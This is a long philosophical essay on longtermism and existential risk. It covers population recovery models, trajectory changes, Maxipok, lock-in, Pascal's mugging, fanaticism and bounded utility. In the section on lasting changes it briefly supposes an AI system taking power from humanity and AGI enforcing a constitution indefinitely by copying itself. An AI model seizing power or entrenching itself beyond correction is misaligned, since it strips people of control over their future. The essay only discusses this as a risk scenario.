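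In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a catastrophe, the survivors have more land each, so they are richer and have more children until the population returns to its limit. The only lives lost are those missing during the recovery. If the recovery takes 300 years and the population averages a quarter below its limit during that time, a future of a million years loses 0.0075% of its lives. The ratio is then about 0.00015.

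The Barro-Becker model, the standard economic model of modern fertility, has no fixed limit on resources. Parents care about both their own consumption and having children. Higher wages let them afford more children but also raise the cost in lost pay of each hour spent on a child. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden put standard values into the model and found that the population partly recovered from shocks that killed less than about 13% of people. Larger shocks led to a permanent loss that was proportionally greater than the original one. According to a forum post about the chapter, the ratio of the permanent loss to the original loss peaks at just under 2.4 for a shock that kills about 35% of people, which implies a permanent loss of almost 84%. For a shock that kills half, the ratio is between 1 and 2, because the permanent loss is greater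 than the original one but cannot exceed 100%.

Alexandrie and Eden take this only as a sign that ratios above 1 are possible. The values come from studies of ordinary economies, which may be poor evidence of how families would behave after a third of humanity had died. A catastrophe on the scale of Parfit's 99% war can't have a ratio above 1.01, so even in this model it could be at most a slightly better target than extinction.

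### A war that destroys capital too

Their stronger case does not depend on those values. Suppose a nuclear war kills half of the world's people and destroys half of its capital. Each surviving worker has as many machines as before, so wages do not change. In the economic models, parents decide how many children to have based on their own wages and wealth, not the size of the world economy, so they have as many as they would have had without the war. The population stays at half of what it would have been, and the ratio is 1.

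This result fails in the Malthusian model if the land survives, because each survivor would then have twice as much land. As Alexandrie notes in an online summary, it holds in all three models only if the disaster destroys natural resources in the same proportion as people. A war that left most farmland usable would not do that.

To show that a donor could actually buy something with a ratio of 1, Alexandrie and Eden combine bednets with investment. Saving a life with bednets costs about $5,000. Providing that person with an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If every extra person makes all later generations proportionally larger, and we can expect 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, each life saved today adds

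10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> lives

A hundred dollars then buys about 2.75 × 10<sup>11</sup> future lives, more than a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking this figure literally, because it requires the Barro-Becker model to hold forever.

The two numbers are also in tension. The very large estimates of future lives mostly assume that people will fill all the available room. If they do, resources limit the population, and an extra family today adds almost nobody in the long run. Survivors of a catastrophe would also eventually reach that limit.

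The Malthusian model describes the present poorly, because fertility has fallen as people have become richer. It could become accurate again if people who inherit a tendency to have large families come to outnumber the rest, or if machines multiply until energy or land runs short. Alexandrie and Eden accept that this would strengthen the case for giving priority to preventing extinction, and mention that such futures might dominate expected-value calculations because they contain the most people.

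Suppose there is a 90% chance that customs keep the population low, leaving 10<sup>11</sup> future lives, and a 10% chance that it grows to its limits, giving 10<sup>24</sup>. If a catastrophe halved the population, the halving would be permanent in the first case, but the survivors would recover in the second. The permanent halving would mean 45 billion fewer future lives in expectation. Extinction would prevent about 10<sup>23</sup> lives in expectation, nearly all of them from the second case. So even someone who thinks recovery is unlikely may have reason to treat extinction as far worse than a halving.

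The forum post also contains an objection to the ratio itself. Alexandrie and Eden treat each catastrophe as a separate target with its own budget, but a vaccine factory lowers the chance of mild, severe and extinction-level pandemics at once. Governments cannot balance spending on a 35% catastrophe against spending on extinction if the same dollar goes to both.

This does not make extinction a special case again. Most pandemics would be small, and in the calibrated model small shocks have ratios below 1, but money meant to prevent extinction also prevents small pandemics. This overlap makes the projects more alike but does not show which is best. Governments may also spend badly even by their own standards. If they ignore a danger because it has never happened, the first few dollars spent on preventing it could be a bargain whatever its ratio.

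### The future as the area under a curve

A smaller population is only one way the future could be permanently worse. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* offers a way to compare many kinds of lasting change. It graphs the value of humanity at each moment against time. The value of the future is the area under the curve, and the value of changing it is the area between the old curve and the new one. This works for any theory that lets us add up value across time, including the total view and critical-level views, but not for one that averages over everyone who ever lives.

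Ord describes four simple changes to the curve of humanity's value over time. An advancement moves the curve to the left, so that everything happens earlier by a fixed amount of time. A speed-up squeezes the curve, so that everything happens faster by a fixed percentage. A gain adds the same amount of value at every moment, and an enhancement raises the value at every moment by the same percentage.

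For example, suppose humanity will last a million years (*T*) and the value of each year will rise steadily from 1 now (*a*) to 100 at the end (*z*). The average year is worth 50.5 (*m*), so the whole future is worth 50.5 million.

| Change | Value if the end date stays fixed | Value if the end comes sooner too |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year (*d*) | (*z* − *a*) × *d* = 99 | −*a* × *d* = −1 |
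| Speed-up of 1% (*g* = 1.01) | (*z* − *m*) × (1 − 1/*g*) × *T* ≈ 490,000 | −*m* × (1 − 1/*g*) × *T* = −500,000 |
| Gain of 0.01 a year (*h*) | *h* × *T* = 10,000 | – |
| Enhancement of 1% (*g* = 1.01) | (*g* − 1) × *m* × *T* = 505,000 | – |

Whether faster progress is good depends on what will eventually end humanity. If the Sun does, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's level with an extra year at the final level. But if a deadly invention does, faster progress also brings the invention forward, so we lose a year without gaining another. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where you reach the best songs sooner but hear one song fewer.

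Raising our chance of surviving near-term existential risks from 80% to 80.8% multiplies the expected value of the future by 1.01. An enhancement that makes every later year 1% better has the same effect. In principle, then, a permanent improvement can matter as much as reducing the risk of extinction.

It is hard to find improvements that would never have happened otherwise. People invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever did it first probably brought its benefits forward rather than adding to them permanently. Similarly, a scientist who makes a discovery ten years before somebody else would have made it gives the world only ten extra years of its benefits. Saving a species from dying out is more likely to make a lasting difference, but Ord classes it as a "gain", a change whose value does not grow with the size of the civilisation. Human extinction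 would clearly be a lasting change, because nobody would be left to reverse it.

### Delay and safety

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom compared the loss from settling space later with the risk of never settling it. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

If a settled civilisation produced the same value every year for a billion years, until its stars burned out, raising the probability of reaching that future by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of it. Galaxies last for several billion years, so the true figure could be higher. The delays to settlement that we could cause or prevent are more like years or decades. Bostrom concluded that for utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

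The comparison assumes a long plateau and a fixed end date. If the value produced each year instead grew with the cube of time, as it might during a steady expansion into space, more of the total would come near the end, and a delay would lose more value. In a billion-year future, reducing the risk by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of 2.5 million years, still far longer than any delay we could cause.

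Exponential growth would change this result. If value rose by 1% a year until the end, a year's delay would make every later year about 1% less valuable, so one percentage point of risk would be worth about one year of delay, not ten million. Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially for so long. After a billion years at 1%, it would have multiplied by a number with over four million digits. A short peak would have a similar effect. If nearly all the future's value came in one century that had to end on a fixed date, reaching that century a year earlier would add about 1%.

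Delay also reduces the value of the future because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Alexandrie and Eden cite an estimate by Ord that each year of delay permanently loses 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>% of the reachable universe. In the billion-year example, this increases the loss from delay by only about a fifth. And if the timing of humanity's end depends on humanity's own progress, delay may cause no loss at all, because the end would come later too.

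So Bostrom's preference for safety over speed holds for most plausible shapes of the curve. But it doesn't cover changes that would improve the future rather than bring it about sooner.

### Bostrom's rule and the futures in between

Bostrom later proposed a rule called Maxipok, which says that anyone pursuing the impartial good should try to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that following this rule can make the future worse.

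In their terms, an action's existential impact is the value of changing the probability of catastrophe, and its trajectory impact is the value of a trajectory change. In their example, an authoritarian world government would end a 1% risk of extinction but make all later history 5% worse. If a free future is worth 1 and extinction 0, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it, yet following Maxipok would mean choosing the government. The government would be the right choice only if it removed a risk greater than 5%.

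Later dangers would not change this ranking, as long as they were the same in both cases, because they would reduce both values by the same proportion. The ranking depends on how long the authoritarian government lasts. If it spoiled only the first tenth of the future's value, the expected value with the government would be 0.995, and Maxipok would be right.

Maxipok would also be safe if trajectory impact could never be large. The assumption that would guarantee this is what MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. It holds that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that no action can move us to anything in between. The futures in the good cluster would have to be very similar in value. If their values ranged from 98 to 100, with worthless futures at 0, moving from the bottom of the range to the top would be worth as much as cutting existential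 risk by two percentage points, and few projects could cut it that much.

As a reason to accept Dichotomy, Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible state. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator, for example, might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid learning it.

A more economic version of the argument is that people run out of ways to spend money on themselves, so in a very rich future they might spend most of their resources on doing good, even if they only weakly wanted to. But selfish wishes can be unlimited too. Somebody might want to collect galaxies, and many people might each want to be the richest person alive. Others might sincerely want to do good and be wrong about what it is. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, one commenter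 replies that people who want to do whatever is right should come to agree as they share evidence. That may be true of them, but not of people who are committed to a particular cause whatever the evidence.

Dichotomy might also hold if value had a low upper limit, because any happy surviving society would then be close to the best possible. But misery probably has no matching limit, so bad futures could still range from mildly bad to appalling.

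A third argument is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other. A civilisation would then achieve almost nothing by comparison unless it wanted that particular thing and made it. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this argument. In one survey, over half of people said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the best experiences could be far better than ordinary ones.

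A person might be offered two ways to spend ten years. In the first, all ten years are as good as the best moments of their life. In the second, they have three days of the best experience possible, followed by almost ten years with no net happiness or suffering. Three days is about a 1,200th of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option apparently thinks the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have had. But humans did not evolve to be happy, and other minds might be capable of much more happiness.

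Even if the best use of resources is vastly better than any other, different groups may control different stars. If the groups who want to use resources in the best way control 40% of them, the future achieves about 40% of its possible value, and each additional percentage point they control adds about one more. Persuading a few more people before the stars are divided could therefore make a permanent difference without preventing any catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi add that we are too uncertain about these questions to rely on Dichotomy. Someone who thinks Dichotomy has an even chance of being true must still allow for many futures of middling value.

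One commenter replies that dividing resources among a vast number of groups could support Dichotomy. Suppose there are ten thousand groups of equal size, each with an independent 50% chance of using its resources well. The share used well would then almost always be within one or two percentage points of 50%, and nobody could do much to improve the outcome except make sure humanity survived until the division. But the groups' choices would probably not be independent. If the groups all descended from a few cultures or AI systems on Earth, an early change in those cultures or systems could affect every group.

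Another commenter objects that Bostrom offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so showing that it sometimes gives the wrong answer does not refute it. This commenter prefers a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most permanent changes that keep us from the best futures would leave less than a tenth of those futures' value, and so would count as existential catastrophes. If that is right, Maxipok remains a good guide, but extinction still isn't uniquely bad, because a lasting tyranny could be almost as bad.

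Another argument for Maxipok is practical. America, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should guide it forever. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a 2025 online discussion, one participant made a related point about donors, saying that preventing extinction has more allies and so may be easier to achieve, but that attempts to improve future values are more neglected.

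### What could last as long as extinction

Extinction is permanent, but Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, doubts that most changes short of extinction would last. People have often tried to change the distant future and failed, and the effects of our actions tend to fade within centuries, if not years.

MacAskill and Assadi think that some set of values or institutions could become permanent this century, which they call lock-in, and that this is at least as likely as extinction. One way it could happen is through artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. Unlike a human dictator, who eventually dies, such a system could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself exactly, storing backups and checking later versions against the original.

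Settling space could also cause lock-in. The distances between stars may make a settled system very easy to defend, in which case the first division of territory could last as long as the stars. Events before settlement could affect who gets which territory. A dictator who holds power for ten years might use that time to prepare for another twenty, and still be in charge when the technology to rule permanently is developed.

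These mechanisms are speculative. An AI system that keeps learning might change its aims or come to interpret its constitution differently. Hutchinson also points out that new technology has often upset the balance of power, and that advanced AI would probably produce a lot of new technology quickly.

In reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance that some event by 2100 will prevent life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation. The first figure is so low partly because he expects that an AI that took power from humanity would settle space itself, and that another intelligent species would evolve if humans died out. But a takeover by an AI that created nothing of value would still be an existential catastrophe, so the first figure is not an estimate of existential risk.

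We also can't decide which problem deserves more effort from the two probabilities alone. If the future is worth 100, removing a 1% chance of losing it gains 1. If there is a 50% chance of lock-in, and better decisions beforehand would make the locked-in future 4% better, those decisions gain 2. The comparison depends on the 4%, and on our knowing which decisions are better. MacAskill accepts that the chance of an event whose effects we could predict is lower than 50%, but he doesn't think it is low enough to eliminate the difference between the two probabilities. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, he and Assadi suggest working on any "grand challenge" in which our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, which is roughly what we would gain by cutting existential risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

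Ben Millwood, another commenter, questions whether survival is more lasting than other changes. Preventing extinction this century secures the distant future only if the time of perils hypothesis is true, and its supporters often appeal to space settlement. But the distances that kept settlers safe could also protect their ideas and institutions, good or bad, from outside interference.

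## Tiny probabilities of vast value

The fourth premise of the argument tells us to rank our options by expected value. If the future could be vast, this can mean choosing a minute chance of saving it over saving many people for certain. Suppose a government can either save a million people from a famine or pay for a project with a 10<sup>−15</sup> chance, one in a thousand trillion, of preventing an existential catastrophe. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> expected future lives, the project is worth

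10<sup>24</sup> × 10<sup>−15</sup> = 10<sup>9</sup> lives

That is a thousand times as many as the famine relief would save. But the project will almost certainly achieve nothing, in which case a million people will have died for no benefit. The larger the possible future, the smaller the chance needed to match the famine relief. If avoiding the catastrophe would lead to 10<sup>58</sup> lives, a chance of 10<sup>−52</sup> would be enough.

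Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, gives a more extreme case. A donor can spend $2,000 either on bednets, which could save one person from dying of malaria, or on research into how to run minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the extremely distant future. Success might allow infinitely many blissful lives, but the chance that this donation brings it about is perhaps one in 10<sup>100</sup>. Expected value theory favours the research, and would still favour it if the bednets saved a billion people and the number of blissful lives were finite, as long as that number exceeded 10<sup>109</sup>.

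Wilkinson defends fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than the certainty of any modest good, though his intuition is that this view must be wrong.

### Pascal's mugging

The best-known example is *Pascal's Mugging*, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill a gigantic number of people. A very short description can specify such a number. In the notation Yudkowsky uses, 3↑↑3 is 3<sup>27</sup>, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The stranger's number is 3↑↑↑↑3. If simpler hypotheses are more probable, adding an arrow makes the threat only slightly less likely but the stakes vastly greater.

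Bostrom later wrote a dialogue in which the victim is Blaise Pascal, and *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* quotes its key figures. Pascal has 10 livres in his wallet, worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger can really do magic at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10<sup>−16</sup>. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10<sup>18</sup>) extra days of happy life in exchange for the wallet. Pascal can find no mistake in the arithmetic, which gives an expected gain of 10<sup>18</sup> × 10<sup>−16</sup>, or 100 days, at the loss of one.

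Pascal could insist that the probability of a promise always shrinks faster than the promise grows. But as Yudkowsky points out in *Pascal's Muggle*, if he started with a low enough probability, he would have to go on disbelieving the stranger even after watching a miracle. A better reply may be that he has no reason to connect the vast reward with handing over his wallet. Keeping it might be just as likely to bring him an equally vast reward, in which case the two possibilities cancel out.

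Existential risks are different because we have evidence about them, and people often put their probability at 1% or more. Ord estimates the risk this century at one in six. But one person may still make only a tiny difference to the risk. At the top of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range, spending $250 billion on health systems would lower the risk of extinction by 0.0002, or one in 5,000. If each dollar contributes equally, a gift of $1,000 would lower it by less than one in a trillion.

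Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, compares longtermist projects with fastening a seatbelt, voting and building safer nuclear reactors. A single act of any of these kinds will probably change nothing. He thinks it is hard to find a view that dismisses the mainstream longtermist projects without also dismissing the ordinary precautions. He also thinks it would be naive to say that reducing existential risk should come first even if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

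This defence works for projects with some evidence behind them, but not for everything that might conceivably affect the future. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks Pascal's descendant for a pint on the grounds that an everyday act has an infinitesimal chance of affecting the future of humanity. If that chance were enough to justify his request, anyone could justify any demand in the same way.

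### The devil's deals

Refusing all such bets also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he keeps offering similar trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

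| Trades | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>1,000</sup> | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>10,000</sup> | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | less than 10<sup>−21</sup> |

Every trade looks like a bargain, but after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die that night.

The general argument starts with any good that is certain to occur. If some larger good would always more than make up for a very slight drop in probability, we can repeat the trade until the probability is as small as we like, and each prospect will be better than the one before. If betterness is also transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then the last prospect, a tiny chance of something vast, is better than the certain good at the start.

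Every theory must therefore be *reckless*, *timid* or *intransitive*. Under a reckless theory, every trade is worth taking. Under a timid theory, at least one is not, because at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. Under an intransitive theory, each deal is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas say little about intransitivity, though they accept that their paradox gives it some support. Intransitivity makes it hard to choose a ticket. If each ticket is worse than the next, and the last is worse than the original, then every ticket is worse than some other.

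Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism, so anyone who rejects fanaticism and keeps transitivity has to be timid.

### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks we should distrust the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

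One of his arguments is about scale. Suppose you think that a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving lives is never better than saving a thousand people for certain, however many lives it might save. Suppose you also think that a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving some number of people, *N*, is better than saving one person for certain. If you multiply the number of people in both options by a thousand, the choice is between a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 1,000*N* people and saving a thousand for certain. You now have to prefer the certain option, even though only the scale has changed.

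If there is no such number, you avoid that inconsistency, but you must accept the worse conclusion that the long shot is never better than a certain benefit, however trivial. There must then be two probabilities between one in a trillion and certainty, as close together as you like, such that an astronomical good at the lower one is no better than a trivial good at the higher one.

Timid theories also make our choices depend on things we cannot affect. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that 1,000 people will exist in a distant galaxy with probability *p*, whatever we do. One option creates 1,000 people here in a few of the cases where that galaxy is empty, with a tiny total probability *q*. The other creates 10<sup>15</sup> people here in all the cases where it is inhabited. If *p* is a trillion times *q*, the second option creates a trillion times as many people with a trillion times the probability.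 But counting both galaxies, the chance that at least 1,000 people exist is *p* + *q* under the first option and only *p* under the second. For some numbers like these, a timid theory has to deny that the second option is better.

Wilkinson's final argument uses the ancient Indus Valley, about which we know little. A hypothetical utilitarian called Ana rejects fanaticism. She thinks a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives is no better than saving one life for certain. She also judges each option by the total value of the world, past and present, and she is extremely unsure how much value there was in the Indus Valley.

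If she is unsure enough about the world's total, saving one life barely changes the probability that the total reaches any particular level. The long shot, with a big enough prize, raises that probability by more at every level, so she has to rank it higher. In this example, her uncertainty is great enough if it follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails, with half of the probability more than a billion lives from the centre.

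But if archaeologists told her exactly how much value there had been, she would go back to ranking the long shot no higher than the certain life, whatever the figure was. Ana must prefer the long shot now even though she knows that learning the figure would change her mind. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

Fanatics have much the same problem, however. The St Petersburg game gives 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and the game is better than any prize it can give. If A and B are two separate plays of the game, a fanatic would want to exchange any prize from B for the chance to play A, even though A is no better than B before either is played. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory allows a game of this kind, even a theory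 that does not use expected values. Wilkinson's last argument is therefore a weaker reason to prefer fanaticism than it first seems.

Fanatics should also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. If our descendants were fanatics, they might spend nearly all their resources looking for infinite value instead of building a utopia, even if they were almost sure that infinite value was impossible. For us the practical difference may be small, since a flourishing civilisation is probably the best placed to find infinite value if it exists. But fanaticism would still give us strange reasons for ordinary choices. For example, the main reason not to smoke would be that you might live long enough for somebody to make you immortal, and avoiding lung cancer would matter much less.

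### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nick Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this idea.

Smith argues that people with limited time cannot work out exact probabilities, so any practical rule must tolerate small errors. On this argument, if we may ignore events with a probability of zero, we may also ignore events with a probability just above zero. Wilkinson replies that the same reasoning would eventually let us ignore everything. A rule that lets us ignore probabilities below some threshold must also tolerate small errors, so we could ignore probabilities below twice the threshold, then three times the threshold, and so on.

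Monton argues that maximising expected value works well if you can repeat a gamble often enough, but we only live once, and nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble until it succeeds. Wilkinson answers that many people make moral choices, so some of their long shots can succeed. This answer works better for separate gambles than for existential risk. If 250 million people each gave $1,000 to the health programme, they would all be betting on the same event, and together they would still have only a one-in-5,000 chance of making the difference.

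The simplest version of the rule, which ignores every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, fails because we can always divide an outcome into more specific ones. A 50% chance of ten happy years consists of countless specific ways those years could go, each with a minute probability. If we ignored them all, we would ignore the ten years. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version, tail discounting, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at each end whose combined probability is below the threshold, except to break ties.

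Tail discounting still has odd results near the threshold. A chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives that is just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life that is just above it. Tail discounting also still favors some long shots above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001, any certain good is worse than a 0.000011 chance of a large enough good.

The implications of a rule like this for existential risk depend on which probabilities it covers. If it covers the chance that your own gift makes the difference, it gives no value to your $1,000 or to anyone else's, even though the whole programme would cut the risk by one in 5,000. Tail discounting instead covers the probabilities of outcomes. If humanity has an 80% chance of a long future, that future is not in the tail, and raising its probability by one in a trillion counts almost exactly as much as it would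 in expected value theory. Petra Kosonen has also argued that ignoring small probabilities need not undermine longtermism. But a future with 10<sup>58</sup> lives may be too improbable to count, even if humanity's survival is likely. Tail discounting would then remove the largest estimates but leave a good case for reducing the risk.

### Aversion to risk

Many people would rather save ten lives for certain than take an even chance of saving nine or eleven. Economists usually represent this by giving each outcome a utility that rises more slowly as the outcome gets better, and then maximising expected utility. This makes long shots less attractive, but rules them out only if utility has an upper limit. If utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, saving a million people has a utility of 1,000. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than 10<sup>30</sup> people has a higher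 expected utility.

Lara Buchak's theory puts risk aversion into the treatment of probabilities instead. The value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome plus each step up in utility to the next outcome, multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup>, good outcomes that may not happen count for less. A one-in-a-million chance then has a weight of one in a trillion, so the prize has to be a million times larger to count as much as it would in expected utility, but a large enough prize still makes the gamble better than a safe option.

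The theory matters more when the future might be bad. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a grand future worth 100 and a 1% chance of an equally vast but miserable one worth −100. All the other possibilities, including early extinction, are worth about zero. The expected value is 2 − 1 = 1. With *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup> and utility equal to value, the risk-weighted figure is

−100 + 0.99<sup>2</sup> × 100 + 0.02<sup>2</sup> × 100 = −1.95

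Now suppose that reducing the risk of extinction makes both vast futures a tenth more likely, raising their probabilities to 2.2% and 1.1%. The expected value rises to 1.1, but the risk-weighted figure falls to −2.14. A risk-averse person who used this formula would think that protecting humanity had made things worse. Richard Pettigrew has argued on similar grounds that risk aversion can favour hastening extinction over preventing it.

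This depends on the numbers. In the earlier example, survival leads to a 90% chance of a future worth 100 and a 10% chance of one worth −500. Raising humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 90% then improves the risk-weighted figure from about −25 to about −20, but certain extinction, with a value of zero, would be better than either.

It is also unclear whose attitude to risk should guide decisions about humanity's future. Buchak's theory uses the attitude of the person choosing, and reasonable people may differ. That makes sense when someone is choosing a pension, but these decisions affect everyone, including people who disagree about risk.

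### An upper limit on value

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to say that the world can only get so good. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the formula for bounded total utilitarianism:

*V*(*o*) = *f*(*v*<sub>1</sub>(*o*) + *v*<sub>2</sub>(*o*) + … + *v*<sub>*n*</sub>(*o*))

Here *v*<sub>*i*</sub>(*o*) is the wellbeing of person *i* in outcome *o*, or zero if that person never exists. The function *f* increases with total wellbeing but never passes a fixed limit. One such function is the hyperbolic tangent, which has a limit of 1. Doubling total wellbeing from 0.1 to 0.2 almost doubles the value, from 0.10 to 0.20, while doubling it from 2 to 4 raises the value only from 0.96 to 0.999.

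MacAskill and Assadi use a future they call common-sense utopia to show the appeal of a limit on how good the future can be. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy. They are free to live as they like without harming others, science advances safely, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Suppose we could trade this future for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. Intuitively, no future is good enough to justify the gamble. If that is right, and we rank gambles by expected value, the best possible future is at most a thousand times as good as common-sense utopia.

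On the total view, a small chance of a vast future can be worth far more than the certainty of common-sense utopia. Sandberg's figure for settlement across many galaxies is 10<sup>38</sup> people, 10<sup>27</sup> times as many as in common-sense utopia. If their lives were as good as those in the utopia and their civilisation lasted as long, a 0.1% chance of that future would be worth 10<sup>24</sup> utopias.

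A limit on value has strange effects on ordinary gambles, though. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that ten billion years of happy life would take you very close to the limit. You can choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives you ten billion happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives you 10<sup>80</sup> happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. The extra happy years add almost no value, so the extra second of misery can make the second bet worse.

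A limit on value does not rule out favoring long shots either. In another of their cases, people live in a utopia whose historians describe an equally happy past, but according to a few unlikely conspiracy theories, the records are false. If the records are true, the world is already close to the limit, and helping everyone alive adds hardly any value. It could therefore be better to help a few people if the conspiracy theories are true than to help everyone alive if the records are true.

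The case against extinction also depends on how high the limit is. If it is too low, the world's value may already be near it because of past lives or distant aliens, and saving our future would add little. If it is very high, or if everything we could add is small compared with what already exists, the formula gives almost the same results as the total view.

Bad futures raise a more serious problem. Misery probably has no matching limit, so the worst futures can be far worse than the best are good. MacAskill and Assadi note that about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems are within reach. If common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future, and somebody could fill all those systems with misery, a chance of more than about one in 10<sup>22</sup> that this will happen would make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

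Fanaticism can also concern disasters. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it to include the view that every bad outcome is less bad than some tiny chance of an extreme disaster. Someone who limits the value of good futures to keep tiny probabilities from determining their choices may still find those choices determined by tiny probabilities of extremely bad futures.

Being fairly sure that value has limits does not rule out fanaticism either. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, ranks options by expected utility, and follows the theories whenever they all agree. Such a person's utility function must be a weighted sum of the functions of the theories they take seriously. If one of those functions has no limit, neither does the sum, so a little confidence in the total view is enough to make them fanatical. One could avoid this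 by following whichever theory seems most likely, but then a view held with 49% confidence might have no influence.

### Futures without an expected value

Everything so far assumes that the future has an expected value. The Pasadena game, mentioned earlier, has none. You toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes *n* tosses, you gain 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*n* units of value when *n* is odd and lose the same amount when *n* is even. The probability of taking *n* tosses is 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, so the expected value should be

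1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + …

In this order, the sum approaches 0.69. Now take one positive term followed by two negative ones:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

This sum contains exactly the same terms, but it approaches 0.35. The order matters because the losses alone add up to infinity, and so do the gains. The losses are half of

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + …

In this series, 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, the next four terms also come to more than 1/2, and so do the eight after that, so the total grows without limit. The gains are larger, so their total also grows without limit. The expected value is therefore infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

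In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that humanity's prospects may be like this. He considers a time so distant that we have no specific evidence about what will happen after it. Anyone still alive then may live in separate clusters, which the expansion of the universe will eventually carry too far apart to affect one another. Each cluster may die out, but it is at least as likely to found a new one. He initially assumes that life in the clusters is equally likely to be good or bad on average.

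Wilkinson replaces this model with a simpler gamble that has the same important features, which he calls the Aquila game. Its probability curve is

*p*(*v*) = *a* ÷ (*b* + |*v*|<sup>3/2</sup>)

where *v* is the total value of the future and *a* and *b* are positive constants. The curve has heavy tails, which means that extreme values become less likely only slowly. For large values, a future a hundred times as good is only about ten times less likely. Each hundredfold step therefore contributes ten times as much to the expected value as the one before, as in the series

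1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + …

The bad futures produce the same series with minus signs. Once again, the result is infinity minus infinity.

If expected value theory is all we have, no option ranks above any other. Saving a child's life is no better than doing nothing, because neither option has an expected value. We cannot even say that two breakfast cereals with exactly the same effects on the future are equally good choices.

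The model is wrong, and the expected value exists, if physics limits the number of future lives to a finite number, however large. But Wilkinson only needs the model to have some chance of being right, because a gamble with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to the Aquila game has no expected value either. He thinks we cannot be certain that growth must stop. For instance, physicists have seriously discussed whether new universes could be created. The problem also remains if the future is more likely to be good than bad, since both tails can still add up to infinity.

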